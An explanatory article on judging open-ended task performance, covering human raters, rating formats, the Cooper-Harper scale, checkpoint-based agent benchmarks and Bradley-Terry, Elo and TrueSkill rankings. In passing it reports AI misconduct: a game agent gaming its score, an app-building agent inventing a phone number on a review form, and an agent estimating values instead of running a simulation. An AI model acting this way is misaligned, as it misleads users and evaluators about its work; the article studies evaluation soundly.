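# Judging Open-Ended Task Performance: Human Raters, Bias Reduction and Limits on Acceptable Behaviour

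## Why some performance cannot be captured by one score

An open-ended task has many acceptable solutions and no formula that scores them all correctly. Examples include steering a robot through a crowded room, drawing up a plan, building a house in a video game and finishing a client's project. To evaluate performance on these tasks, people mostly rely on human judges. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted several judging methods from education, medicine and aviation.

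A delivery robot might have to carry medicine 20 metres along a hospital corridor while a patient on crutches and two nurses walk towards it. It could take one of three routes. On the straight route, it drives down the middle at full speed and arrives in 33 seconds, but the patient has to stop and lean against the wall. On the wide route, it moves to the right early, passes everyone with about a metre to spare, and travels 21 metres in 35 seconds. On the stop-and-wait route, it follows the straight line but stops whenever somebody comes near, once in a doorway that a nurse needs, and arrives after 70 seconds.

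All three routes get full marks for arrival, which ignores everything that happened on the way. The straight route is fastest, but only the robot's time is counted. The measure leaves out the seconds that the patient and the nurse lost, and a delay counts the same whether the robot made way for someone or its software froze. On path length, the straight route ties with the stop-and-wait route, and the wide route comes last because its extra metre counts as waste. Robotics researchers often combine arrival and length in a single figure, Success weighted by Path Length, which multiplies 1 for arriving or 0 for failing by the shortest possible length divided by the length driven. The wide route scores 20/21, or about 0.95, and the other two score 1, although most people who had been in the corridor would probably pick the wide route.

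*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a small wheeled robot's steering software in a Turin laboratory. Each version drove the robot down a short hallway five times towards a person walking the other way. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 5 on safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight, without knowing which version had been driving. DWA, which takes account only of nearby obstacles, arrived every time and took the shortest path of the eight, averaging 3.91 metres in 10.99 seconds, but its mean rating was 1.75. SFM-MPPI, which plans further ahead and adds a penalty for disturbing people, also arrived every time. It drove 35 centimetres further, took 10.72 seconds and had a mean rating of 3.85. The two versions were nearly equal on arrival, time and path length, but participants rated them about two points apart. This difference is only a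 tendency, because each version had just five runs and the gap was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Even many measures combined may not match human judgement. Engineers can log a robot's smallest distance to a person, or the time that everyone in the corridor needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists both, and notes that reviews of the field have found close to a hundred measures in use. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such measures together agree with human ratings. Seventy people rated 24 robot runs from top-down animations, and the researchers computed eleven measures for the same runs. They then sorted the runs into two groups by the ratings, and separately into two groups by the eleven measures. On an index where 1 means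 identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the two groupings scored −0.04.

The researchers then tried all 2,047 subsets of the eleven measures, and the best subset reached 0.54. Some of that overlap may be luck, because with so many subsets and only 24 runs, some will fit by chance, and the researchers did not check the best subset on fresh runs. Individually, a few measures did follow the ratings, including the distance to the nearest person and the time to the goal. Path length added little. Computed measures therefore carry some information about how people will judge, and time carries more of it than the Turin hallway results suggest.

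### What "cannot be reduced to numbers" means

A rating of 3.85 and a path length of 4.26 metres are both numbers, but they come from different sources. Software computes path length from the trajectory, the full step-by-step record of what an agent (the robot, program or person doing the task) did during one attempt. A rating summarises the judgement of a rater, a person who judges a performance. Francis and colleagues accordingly separate algorithmic measures from surveyed ones. They class learned metrics as algorithmic, although these are models that researchers train to predict the scores human raters would give.

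A trajectory also includes more than the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The trajectory includes that message and every step before it.

Nobody has a formula, fixed before the performance, that gives every trajectory in an open-ended task the score that informed people would give it. One reason is that the right score can depend on the robot's purpose. Francis and colleagues mention a hospital crash-cart robot that brings an emergency drug to a doctor, and for that robot politeness matters less than getting there. If the crash-cart robot and a mail robot drove exactly the same straight route, they would deserve different verdicts, so no function of the trajectory alone can be right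 about both.

One can of course feed in the context as well. Francis and colleagues do this in outline. They name seven qualities: safety, comfort, legibility (whether others can infer where the robot is heading), politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, and proactivity. An eighth principle, context, sets how much each of them counts. In its simplest form that would be a weighted sum,

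$$\text{score}(\tau, c) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i(c)\, q_i(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $c$ the context, $q_i$ how well the robot did on quality $i$, and $w_i$ the weight of that quality. But the difficulty has only moved to the right-hand side. Comfort, for one, is the absence of annoyance and stress in the people nearby, so to fill in its value someone has to find out how those people felt. And the best way to choose the weights, Francis and colleagues write, remains open. They think the weights might even have to change in the course of a single drive.

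Human judgement can be more valid than a simple measurement but less reliable. In the theory of testing, reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same performance agree, and validity is how far a judgement measures the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. Timing a recording of the straight route with a stopwatch gives 33 seconds every time, which is very reliable but hardly valid as a measure of consideration for patients. Five nurses who watch the same recording may give five different scores that still measure consideration better. To bring such scores closer together, organisers often give raters a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. This helps only if the criteria are definite, and Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. A rubric can also reduce validity if its writer forgot something that matters.

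### When the measure becomes the target

An incomplete formula does limited harm as long as nobody optimises for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A related problem in AI is specification gaming, where a system fulfils the written objective in a way its designers did not want.

In a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to get a high score discovered that it could loop forever, collecting power-ups that gave bonus points. Its score rose greatly, but it never finished the race. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) attributes such cases to training that treats the score as the single source of truth about the best behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly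 flawed, of what the designers want. A hospital robot trained on arrival time alone would learn to take the straight route for the same reason.

Shah and colleagues designed their competition without a scoring formula. Entrants were to train agents for four tasks in the building game Minecraft, each described in a paragraph of plain English. One task was to create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Raters who had read the same paragraph would watch videos of two agents and pick the one that did better. The organisers hoped that a second set of raters would give similar results, but conceded that the verdicts would not be exactly the same. They also wrote that entrants should optimise for how the raters will judge, whatever the organisers might care about. Goodhart's law therefore applies to ratings too, since an agent can learn to look good on video. Raters still have an advantage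 over a formula because they can object to something nobody thought of in advance.

Fixed checks also go wrong in the other direction and reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, on a test in booking flights, found a loophole in the booking policy and with it a better solution for the customer. The test as written counted this as a failure. (Whether the airline would have agreed that the solution was better is another matter.)

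### Better, good, acceptable

People who judge open-ended tasks often treat three separate questions as one: which of two performances is better, how good a performance is, and whether it is acceptable.

Comparisons rank performances but do not show whether any of them is acceptable. A nurse may prefer the wide route to the stop-and-wait route, and the stop-and-wait route to the straight one, without wanting any of the three used on her ward. Statistical methods can turn many such choices into a scale that shows how far apart the routes are, but the scale does not show where acceptable performance begins.

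A quality score does not show whether behaviour is acceptable either. In the Turin hallway, one steering version, ORCA, reached its goal in only three runs of five, and Trepella and colleagues report that its uncertain motion led to collisions in some of the passing or crossing runs. Its mean rating in the hallway was still 2.60, well above the 1.75 for DWA, which reached the goal every time. Participants were told to grade the robot regardless of the result, so neither rating is a mistake. But these averages are of little use to a hospital with a hard limit that disqualifies a robot for any collision with a patient. Averages also hide rare failures. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of four has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three, which is the relevant figure if every crossing has to go well.

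Acceptability is a yes-or-no judgement, and many different performances can earn a yes. The envelope is the set of behaviours that count as acceptable in a given situation. For a mail robot, both the wide route and the stop-and-wait route may lie inside it, but for the crash cart the stop-and-wait route surely does not. Some routes inside the envelope are still better than others. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ranking "generally subjective" because the order of routes that all reach the destination depends on how much one cares about safety, comfort, naturalness and other preferences.

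Some software firms keep these questions separate in practice. Descript, which sells a video editor with a built-in AI agent, tests the agent on three dimensions that Anthropic quotes as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". How well the agent does a task is a matter of degree in a way that breaking a customer's file is not, and extra points for elegance do not obviously make up for a broken file.

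Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, surveyed more than 125 papers and found a similar split in people's reasons for testing AI systems. Some want to compare systems, either to choose the most suitable one or to follow progress. Others seek assurance by finding the conditions under which a system works reliably or a limit on how badly it can behave. (A further group wants to understand why a system behaves as it does, which none of the three questions covers.) Benchmarks, the standard test collections used for comparison, typically report averages, while safety tests often look for the worst case. A mean is a sensible basis for choosing between two robots but a poor one for deciding whether to let either near patients.

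### Five levels of AI evaluation

Tests of AI systems began with questions that have one right answer and have moved towards tasks that have no single right answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges current methods on five levels, and its web version sets out what each is good for.

1. Single questions, as in the exam-style collections MMLU and GPQA. Marking is automatic, and evaluators can cover a broad range of knowledge. But people rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model, so validity is low, and the best models now score too near the top for the results to separate them.
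2. Open-ended chat, as in WildBench. Free answers capture more nuance than a ticked box. The exchanges remain short, a single turn or a few.
3. Agent tests that check only the outcome. In SWE-bench an agent repairs a fault in real software, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works. The task is realistic, but nobody looks at how the agent went about it, and the people who maintain the software would turn down many of the repairs that pass.
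4. Agent tests with log analysis. Here evaluators examine the trajectory too, and so find errors and specification gaming behind a pass mark. The tasks are still predefined and run in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment.
5. Open-world evaluations. Agents work on one long task or a handful of them, usually in a real setting, and people may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test. Evaluators study the logs in depth instead of adding up a score. They learn what an agent can do under favourable conditions, which is some way short of what it does on a typical day. They give up exact repetition and a common standard, and they need experts with time to spare. They also lose most of their power to rank agents, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two agents do.

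The grading method can blur the line between an outcome-only test and an open-world evaluation. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, for expert reviewers to grade by hand, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation. But others commonly report results graded by an AI model, which makes it much like an outcome-only test. Even an open-world evaluation, the top level, does not settle how good a piece of work is. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw something well below what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the enthusiasts were comparing the compiler with what agents could do before, and the critics with production software.

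Their own first trial shows how much the assessment depends on what evaluators examine. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A test of the outcome alone would have recorded a pass. But the app's sound switch had no effect, and one of its store screenshots had visible formatting errors. The logs also contained a phone number that the agent had made up for Apple's review form, although in the same run it had asked for help when it could not find its login details.

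Apple's reviewers found the submission acceptable, but someone who objects to invented data on official forms might not. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable human inputs, and they suspect this encouraged it to make up the number. A single run cannot show whether another agent would have done better.

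## What raters are shown and what they are asked

Apple's reviewers approved the breathing-exercise app, and researchers who read the agent's logs found an invented phone number in its paperwork. The two groups judged the same work from different evidence. Anyone who organises a rating exercise has to decide what raters see and what question they answer, and these decisions can change the scores even when the performance stays the same. Suppose a hospital wants its nurses to judge two versions of its delivery robot's steering software.

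### Setting up a judgement

The organisers first choose which attempts the nurses will see. If each supplier sends in its best video, the ratings will mostly reflect how well the suppliers pick videos. Showing several attempts drawn at random is safer, because the same software can do well on one run and badly on the next. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute typically collect five answers to every question they put to a language model. Test pilots who rate how an aircraft handles usually fly one practice run and two recorded runs, with a third recorded run if those two disagree, according to Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009) in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*.

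A small random sample can miss the bad attempts. For *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of a practical exam for trainee doctors, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) sorted the candidates into three bands by their original score and drew videos from each band in proportion. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink used software to grade AI-written laboratory plans at the AI Security Institute, then had two experts recheck five plans per task from those the software rated feasible. This kind of check can catch bad plans that the software passed, but not good plans that it failed, because the experts see only plans that passed.

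The form of the evidence affects what raters can judge. A video shows the robot's manner but may miss the nurse waiting behind a door. A log records every stop to the tenth of a second but not how the patient felt. The finished delivery shows only that the medicine arrived. In a study by Dankbaar and colleagues, raters scored 22 trainees live, and eight raters later scored the same performances on video. The video raters gave a mean of 6.9 on a ten-point scale, against 7.3 live, and on a checklist they credited 82% of the critical decisions, against 93% live. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. A rater watching a recording cannot ask the trainee a question or move to get a better view, but may also feel less sympathy. Either way, the hospital should not score one version live and the other on video.

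The nurses should not know which version they are watching. This is easy to arrange when they rate from logs. *Development and Testing of Screen-Based and Psychometric Instruments for Assessing Resident Performance* describes an operating-room simulator in which trainees entered their actions on a screen. Expert raters worked from timelines of those entries, so they did not know who the trainee was or which experimental condition applied. Video is harder to blind because a nurse may recognise the robot's casing. Blinding should also have a limit. Bailey and colleagues would hide an aircraft's engineering details from the pilot, but nothing that the pilot needs for the evaluation. Likewise, the nurses need to know whether they are looking at a mail robot or a crash cart.

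Both versions should face the same situation, and it has to be hard enough to bring out their faults. In one standard landing test, the pilot approaches the runway about 300 feet to one side and has to swing across at a height of 200 feet. A pilot who does this gently may never find a fault that a quicker correction would expose. Ratings agree better when engineers prescribe the manoeuvre in detail, but Bailey and colleagues recommend letting pilots try different techniques while the engineers are still looking for hidden problems. Similarly, having the patient always walk down the left side of the corridor would make the robots easy to compare but could hide the same sort of fault.

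Each nurse should get the runs in a different random order, because seeing one performance can affect how the next is judged. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) compared three ways of rating paintings and assigned 100 people to each of the six possible orders. Bailey and colleagues also balance the order, and they include clearly good and clearly bad aircraft to remind pilots how wide the scale is. They advise repeating 10 to 20% of the evaluations, without telling the pilot, to test consistency.

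Raters may be answering different questions. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) describes an airline pilot who rated the landing approach of a transport plane. He gave some versions a 5 or a 6, which on the scale in use meant acceptable but in need of improvement. He later said that his airline would not take any plane rated worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper believe he had rated as a pilot and was now speaking for management.

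The question should therefore specify whose point of view raters should take. For *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), two experts compared 400 pairs of chatbot conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make them, as the user, more likely to talk to the system again. Any written guidance for graders also has to fit the question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that if a correct answer must contain two of five items, the question has to specify two. Their institute usually goes through two or three rounds of trial answers and revision, and treats difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work.

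Finally, the rater gives a reason for the rating. Cooper and Harper considered a pilot's comments part of the data and wanted pilots to describe what they saw and felt in plain words, during the flight or immediately after it. Engineers can use the comments to tell whether an objection concerned the aircraft or an incidental feature of the experiment. Similarly, if a nurse explains that they gave a robot a 2 because its motor whined, engineers know not to attribute the score to its steering.

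Organisers can also ask raters how sure they are, which separates a firm 3 from a guess and shows which runs need a second opinion, though a confident rater can still be wrong. Without that question, raters tend to show hesitation in other ways. Cooper and Harper observe that a pilot who gives a 4½ is generally reluctant to commit to either a 4 or a 5.

### Four answer formats

The simplest format is a free rating scale, a row of numbers with at most a word attached to each. It measures how good a performance seems to the rater, and it takes little work because the workload grows only in proportion to the number of performances. Its weakness is that raters interpret the numbers differently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that even after careful training, these interpretations can vary substantially between people, and from day to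 day in the same person. In one image-quality project it describes, seven rating sessions each produced a different scale, and the researchers needed eight further experiments to align the scores.

A scale with described levels measures a performance against a written standard instead of a rater's private idea, but someone has to write the levels and train people to use them. It fails when a performance does not fit the sequence of levels. Pencharz and colleagues scored the laboratory plans from 0 to 10. Each level included all the requirements of the levels below it, and a plan needed at least a 5 to count as feasible. Two plans that lack the same early component both score 2, even if one would have scored 3 with that component and the other 8. To tell such plans apart, the institute also awards separate points for everything a plan gets right.

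In a pairwise comparison the rater only says which of two performances is better, so nobody has to keep a constant standard in mind. The cost rises quickly. To compare each of $n$ performances with every other takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 45 for ten performances. And the winner of every comparison may still be a poor robot.

A rubric or checklist divides the performance into items, which the rater ticks or scores one by one. It measures whether particular things happened and gives the performer specific feedback. Most of the effort comes before the first rating, when experts must anticipate what will matter. It fails if the experts leave something out, or if raters disagree about what an item is worth.

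Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) tried two of these formats on the same videos in *To Rate or Not To Rate*. The videos showed an animated figure gesturing as it spoke, and three machine-learning models of different quality generated the gestures. The figure spoke the same sentence in both videos of a pair. Of 130 people recruited online, 100 passed the attention checks. Each judged ten pairs in both formats, choosing the video with the more human-like movements or calling a draw, and scoring each video from 1 to 5. Half the participants made the choices first, and the other half gave the scores first.

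Comparisons and scores both showed the large difference in quality between models, but their rankings of individual videos agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 (1 would mean identical order). The average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for scores. Single raters agreed poorly in either format (0.23 and 0.14 on a stricter index). A page took 25 seconds with comparisons and 31 with scores, but this difference overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each scoring page yielded two scores rather than one choice, and only the comparison page let people play both videos at once.

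Comparisons are not always more reliable than ratings. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) had raters judge whether computer-written summaries were true to the original news articles. They used either a rating scale or best-worst scaling, in which a rater picks only the best and worst of a set and so avoids most of the work of comparing every pair. The researchers measured how closely the results from one half of the raters matched those from the other half, with 100 as a perfect match. On one collection of articles, the rating scale scored 45.61 and best-worst scaling 87.65. On another, the rating scale was slightly ahead, with 92.77 against 90.31. A pilot on the hospital's own videos would therefore be a better guide than a general rule. The hospital can also use both formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026)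 treats ratings and comparisons as tools that differ in accuracy and cost, and argues that they can be especially useful together.

Checklists look more objective than scales, but in the emergency-medicine exam they were less reliable. Eight raters watched the 22 videos and filled in a checklist of critical decisions, a set of seven-point scales for separate skills, and one ten-point scale for overall performance. Dankbaar and colleagues report these results:

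| Format | Agreement between single raters (1 = perfect) | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: action correct | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist: action timely | 0.39 | 5 |
| Clinical skill scales | 0.49 | 4 |
| Communication scales | 0.27 | 13 |
| Overall scale | 0.50 | 4 |

The raters came from different medical specialties and, when asked, disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Checklist scores also depended heavily on the case. Trainees who treated a patient bleeding after an accident completed only 40% of the items correctly and on time, while those on the other three cases completed more than 90%. Yet the bleeding-case trainees' mean overall score, 7.44 out of 10, was no lower than the other groups'. Dankbaar and colleagues suspect that checklists reward the thoroughness of beginners, whereas experts often skip steps and still reach the right answer.

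Their conclusion that global scales should replace checklists in general goes too far. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a test of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. Each checklist item had five grades instead of a yes or no, which may explain the difference. The communication scales in the Dutch exam also did worse than the checklist, so using a scale doesn't guarantee that raters will agree.

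### The Cooper-Harper scale

Test pilots have used one scale with described levels for more than half a century. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published it in 1969 to rate handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft through a given task. The pilot who flies the task also gives the rating, because only the pilot knows how much effort it took. A skilled pilot can land a bad aircraft as accurately as a good one by working harder, so instruments may record two equally good landings, but the extra work leaves less attention for navigation, the radio or an emergency.

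Before giving a number, the pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions. Is the aircraft controllable? Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable workload? Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? The first "no" determines the band, and the pilot uses the descriptions within it to choose the number. Many of these descriptions refer to compensation, the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to make up for an aircraft's faults.

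| First "no" | Rating | Descriptions within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable? | 10 | Pilot will lose control during part of the task |
| Adequate performance? | 7–9 | 7: control not in doubt; 8: considerable compensation to keep control; 9: intense compensation to keep control |
| Satisfactory? | 4–6 | 4: desired performance with moderate compensation; 5: adequate performance with considerable compensation; 6: adequate performance with extensive compensation |
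| None | 1–3 | 1 and 2: compensation not a factor; 3: minimal compensation |

Engineers define "desired" and "adequate" performance for each task in advance. For the landing with the sideways swing, Bailey and colleagues define a desired landing as one that touches down 1,000 to 1,500 feet past the start of the runway, within 10 feet of the centreline, while sinking at less than 4 feet per second. An adequate landing touches down between 750 and 2,250 feet, within 27 feet of the centreline, at less than 7 feet per second. Desired performance also excludes pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other and the plane starts to rock. Otherwise, a pilot who happened to touch down in the right spot while the plane was rocking could claim a desired landing.

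A pilot's best landing might touch down at 1,800 feet, 15 feet off the centreline and sinking at 5 feet per second. The aircraft is controllable. The landing misses the desired standard on all three measures but meets the adequate one, and the pilot finds the workload tolerable, so the answer to the second question is yes and the answer to the third is no. A rating of 4 requires desired performance, so the rating is 5 or 6, depending on how hard the pilot had to work.

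Pilots can still disagree about a rating even when they are given standards. In one test programme, some aircraft rolled very abruptly in response to the controls. Pilots could still achieve desired performance if they moved the stick smoothly and deliberately. Some rated these aircraft 4. Others rated them 7 because they considered the fault so objectionable that the engineers had to remove it. Bailey and colleagues think both ratings described the aircraft accurately, and the pilots' comments made clear why they disagreed. An average of 5½ would have suggested that the aircraft took considerable or extensive effort to land merely adequately, which neither group described.

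Cooper and Harper had warned against such arithmetic. Their scale ranks aircraft, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4, which crosses a boundary between bands, is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They also discouraged ratings of 3½, 6½ and 9½, which fall between bands and let a pilot avoid choosing one, the decision that matters most. The hospital could use their sequence of questions for its robots, but it would first have to define an adequate passing distance.

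### Dividing work into checkable parts

Designers of tests for AI agents increasingly split a long task into conditions that a program can check. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim from receipts scattered across an email account and a bank's website. The tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. A program compares the computer's final state with all of them, so the agent may start with either the form or the receipts.

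A language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions when ordinary code cannot judge something, such as whether an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. The designers also look for checks that are too lenient or too strict. If a task calls for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. A rigid check might reject a correct file over a harmless difference in formatting. Two people complete each task before it enters the collection, and trial runs by several agents reveal solutions that the task's author had not thought of.

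Checkpoints give credit for unfinished work, so a score can overstate how well an agent performs. In the results from June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. For example, an expense claim that lacks one receipt may pass most of its checkpoints but still not be reimbursed.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Agents' Last Exam*, a collection of 1,490 professional tasks, by putting pass-or-fail gates in front of many of the scores. In one task, the agent turns an orchestral recording into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes in a form that software can play. Its mark is

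$$S = G\,(0.3\,p + 0.3\,r + 0.2\,d + 0.1\,i + 0.1\,l)$$

where $p$, $r$, $d$, $i$ and $l$ are marks from 0 to 1 for pitch, rhythm, dynamics, instruments and page layout. The gate $G$ is 1 if the agent delivers the score as a PDF, the MIDI file and a valid screenshot, and 0 otherwise. With marks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 1 and 0.7, an agent would score 0.78, and without the PDF it would score 0. This happened to an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. It exported the MIDI file, but the evaluators could not confirm the PDF or the screenshot, so the musical quality never counted.

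Some gates are hard limits in the ordinary sense. A plan for a cutting machine, for example, scores 0 if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished surface. The gate in the music task mostly checks that the agent delivered everything required, so a 0 there is weak evidence about the agent's musical ear. Sun and colleagues therefore report both the share of tasks with full marks and the mean score. The agent Codex with the model GPT-5.5 got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest tier's tasks, with a mean score of 64.7%, and on 0% of the hardest tier's, with a mean score of 11.2%.

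This precision rules out the most open-ended tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nobody can check the result objectively. They prefer to have the agent reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare maps, characters and events with the original. That still tests a good deal of skill, but not whether the agent can think up a game worth playing. *OSWORLD 2.0* likewise narrows the instructions or removes the task when the range of valid results cannot be bounded.

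A rubric for an open-ended task can leave out good solutions. Pencharz and colleagues concede that a plan scores too low if it uses a valid but unlisted method, and that listing every method takes experts a great deal of time. A rubric item can also be easy to check but unimportant. For one task, a plan for genetically modifying petunias, the rubric required the exact name of the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The grading software often accepted a generic vector. Experts who applied the rubric strictly downgraded more than 70% of the plans they rechecked, commonly over this point. Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether naming the exact vector makes much difference to the chance of success.

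Checks on the final result can also miss what an agent did along the way. One task in *Agents' Last Exam* required measurements from a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould. The agent estimated some of the values instead of taking them from a finished simulation, and still scored 0.476. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent might upload a software project as instructed but leak a secret access key with it. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes extra checks for such side effects on a subset of tasks and reports them separately, so the completion rate does not measure how often agents leaked something while completing a task.

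## From separate judgements to a ranking

Suppose the hospital's nurses have compared three versions of the steering software, two at a time. Version A won 8 of 10 trials against B, and B won 6 of 10 against C. Nobody has compared A with C. The hospital wants a single ranking and also wants to know how far apart the versions are.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods for this job build on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each version one number, its strength $\theta$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

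$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in strength into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The natural logarithm of the odds turns results back into differences in strength. A beat B 8 to 2, so it leads by $\ln 4 = 1.39$. B beat C 6 to 4, so it leads by $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. Differences add up, so A is 1.79 ahead of C, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 86% of the time.

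Twenty trials provide only weak evidence for that figure. A version that wins 8 of 10 could have a true win rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If A had won all ten, its estimated lead would be infinite, so software for fitting the model often adds a penalty that pulls the estimated strengths towards the average.

Now suppose the nurses also compare A with C, and A and C win five trials each. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. These strengths imply that A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 63% of the time, and C beats B 53% of the time. C ranks above B, even though B won six of their ten trials, because C did much better against A than B did.

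Raters may also call draws. The statistician Roger Davidson extended the model in 1970 to include them. In his version, a draw is most likely when the two performances are equally good. A severe rater is severe to both sides, so comparisons mostly don't need the severity corrections that scores may need.

### Elo and TrueSkill

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. It uses the same logistic curve but updates the strengths after every result instead of fitting them all at once:

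$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + K\,\big(y - \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a draw, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. B's strength moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. On the chess rating scale, each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so A's original lead over B is 241 points. With $K$ set to 32 points, A gains 6.4 points if it beats B again and loses 25.6 if B beats it.

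Elo gives recent results more weight than old ones, so the same results in a different order produce different ratings. This weighting suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a frozen version of a robot's software stays the same, so there is little reason to favour its recent trials over earlier ones.

An Elo rating also looks the same whether it rests on five games or five hundred. Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players in online games, and the organisers of the Minecraft competition used it too. It stores two numbers for each competitor, an estimate of skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $s$, and assumes that performance varies randomly around skill with a spread of $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the chance that A beats B is

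$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve shaped much like the logistic one. The more uncertain the two estimates, the closer the prediction stays to 50%.

In TrueSkill's standard settings, a newcomer starts with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If it loses to a veteran whose skill is also 25 but whose uncertainty is only 2, the newcomer drops by about 5.3 points and the veteran gains 0.3. Both uncertainties then shrink. TrueSkill counts a result as a draw when the two performances differ by less than a set margin, and a draw moves the two skill estimates closer together. Leaderboards often sort by skill minus three times the uncertainty ($\mu - 3s$), which makes it hard to reach the top on a few lucky wins.

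### RoboArena

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried ranking seven policies by comparing them on real robot arms. A policy here is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 comparisons, all on the same type of arm.

An evaluator requested two policies from a central server, which picked a pair at random and revealed only their network addresses. The evaluator then arranged a scene, made up a task, such as putting tape in a drawer or flipping a blue switch, and ran the policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy was better by whatever standard they chose, and explained why.

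To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress. That made 4,284 runs in total, seven for each of the 612 comparisons. The average progress scores gave a reference ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. In RoboArena the tasks varied, and a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assumed that each comparison belongs to one of $T$ hidden groups of tasks:

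$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty. The offset $\psi_{A,t}$ allows A to be better or worse at such tasks than its overall strength suggests. Each term is $\nu_t$ times the chance that A solves a task and B does not. The fitting procedure uses only the preferences, and alternates between estimating which group each comparison belongs to and adjusting the other numbers.

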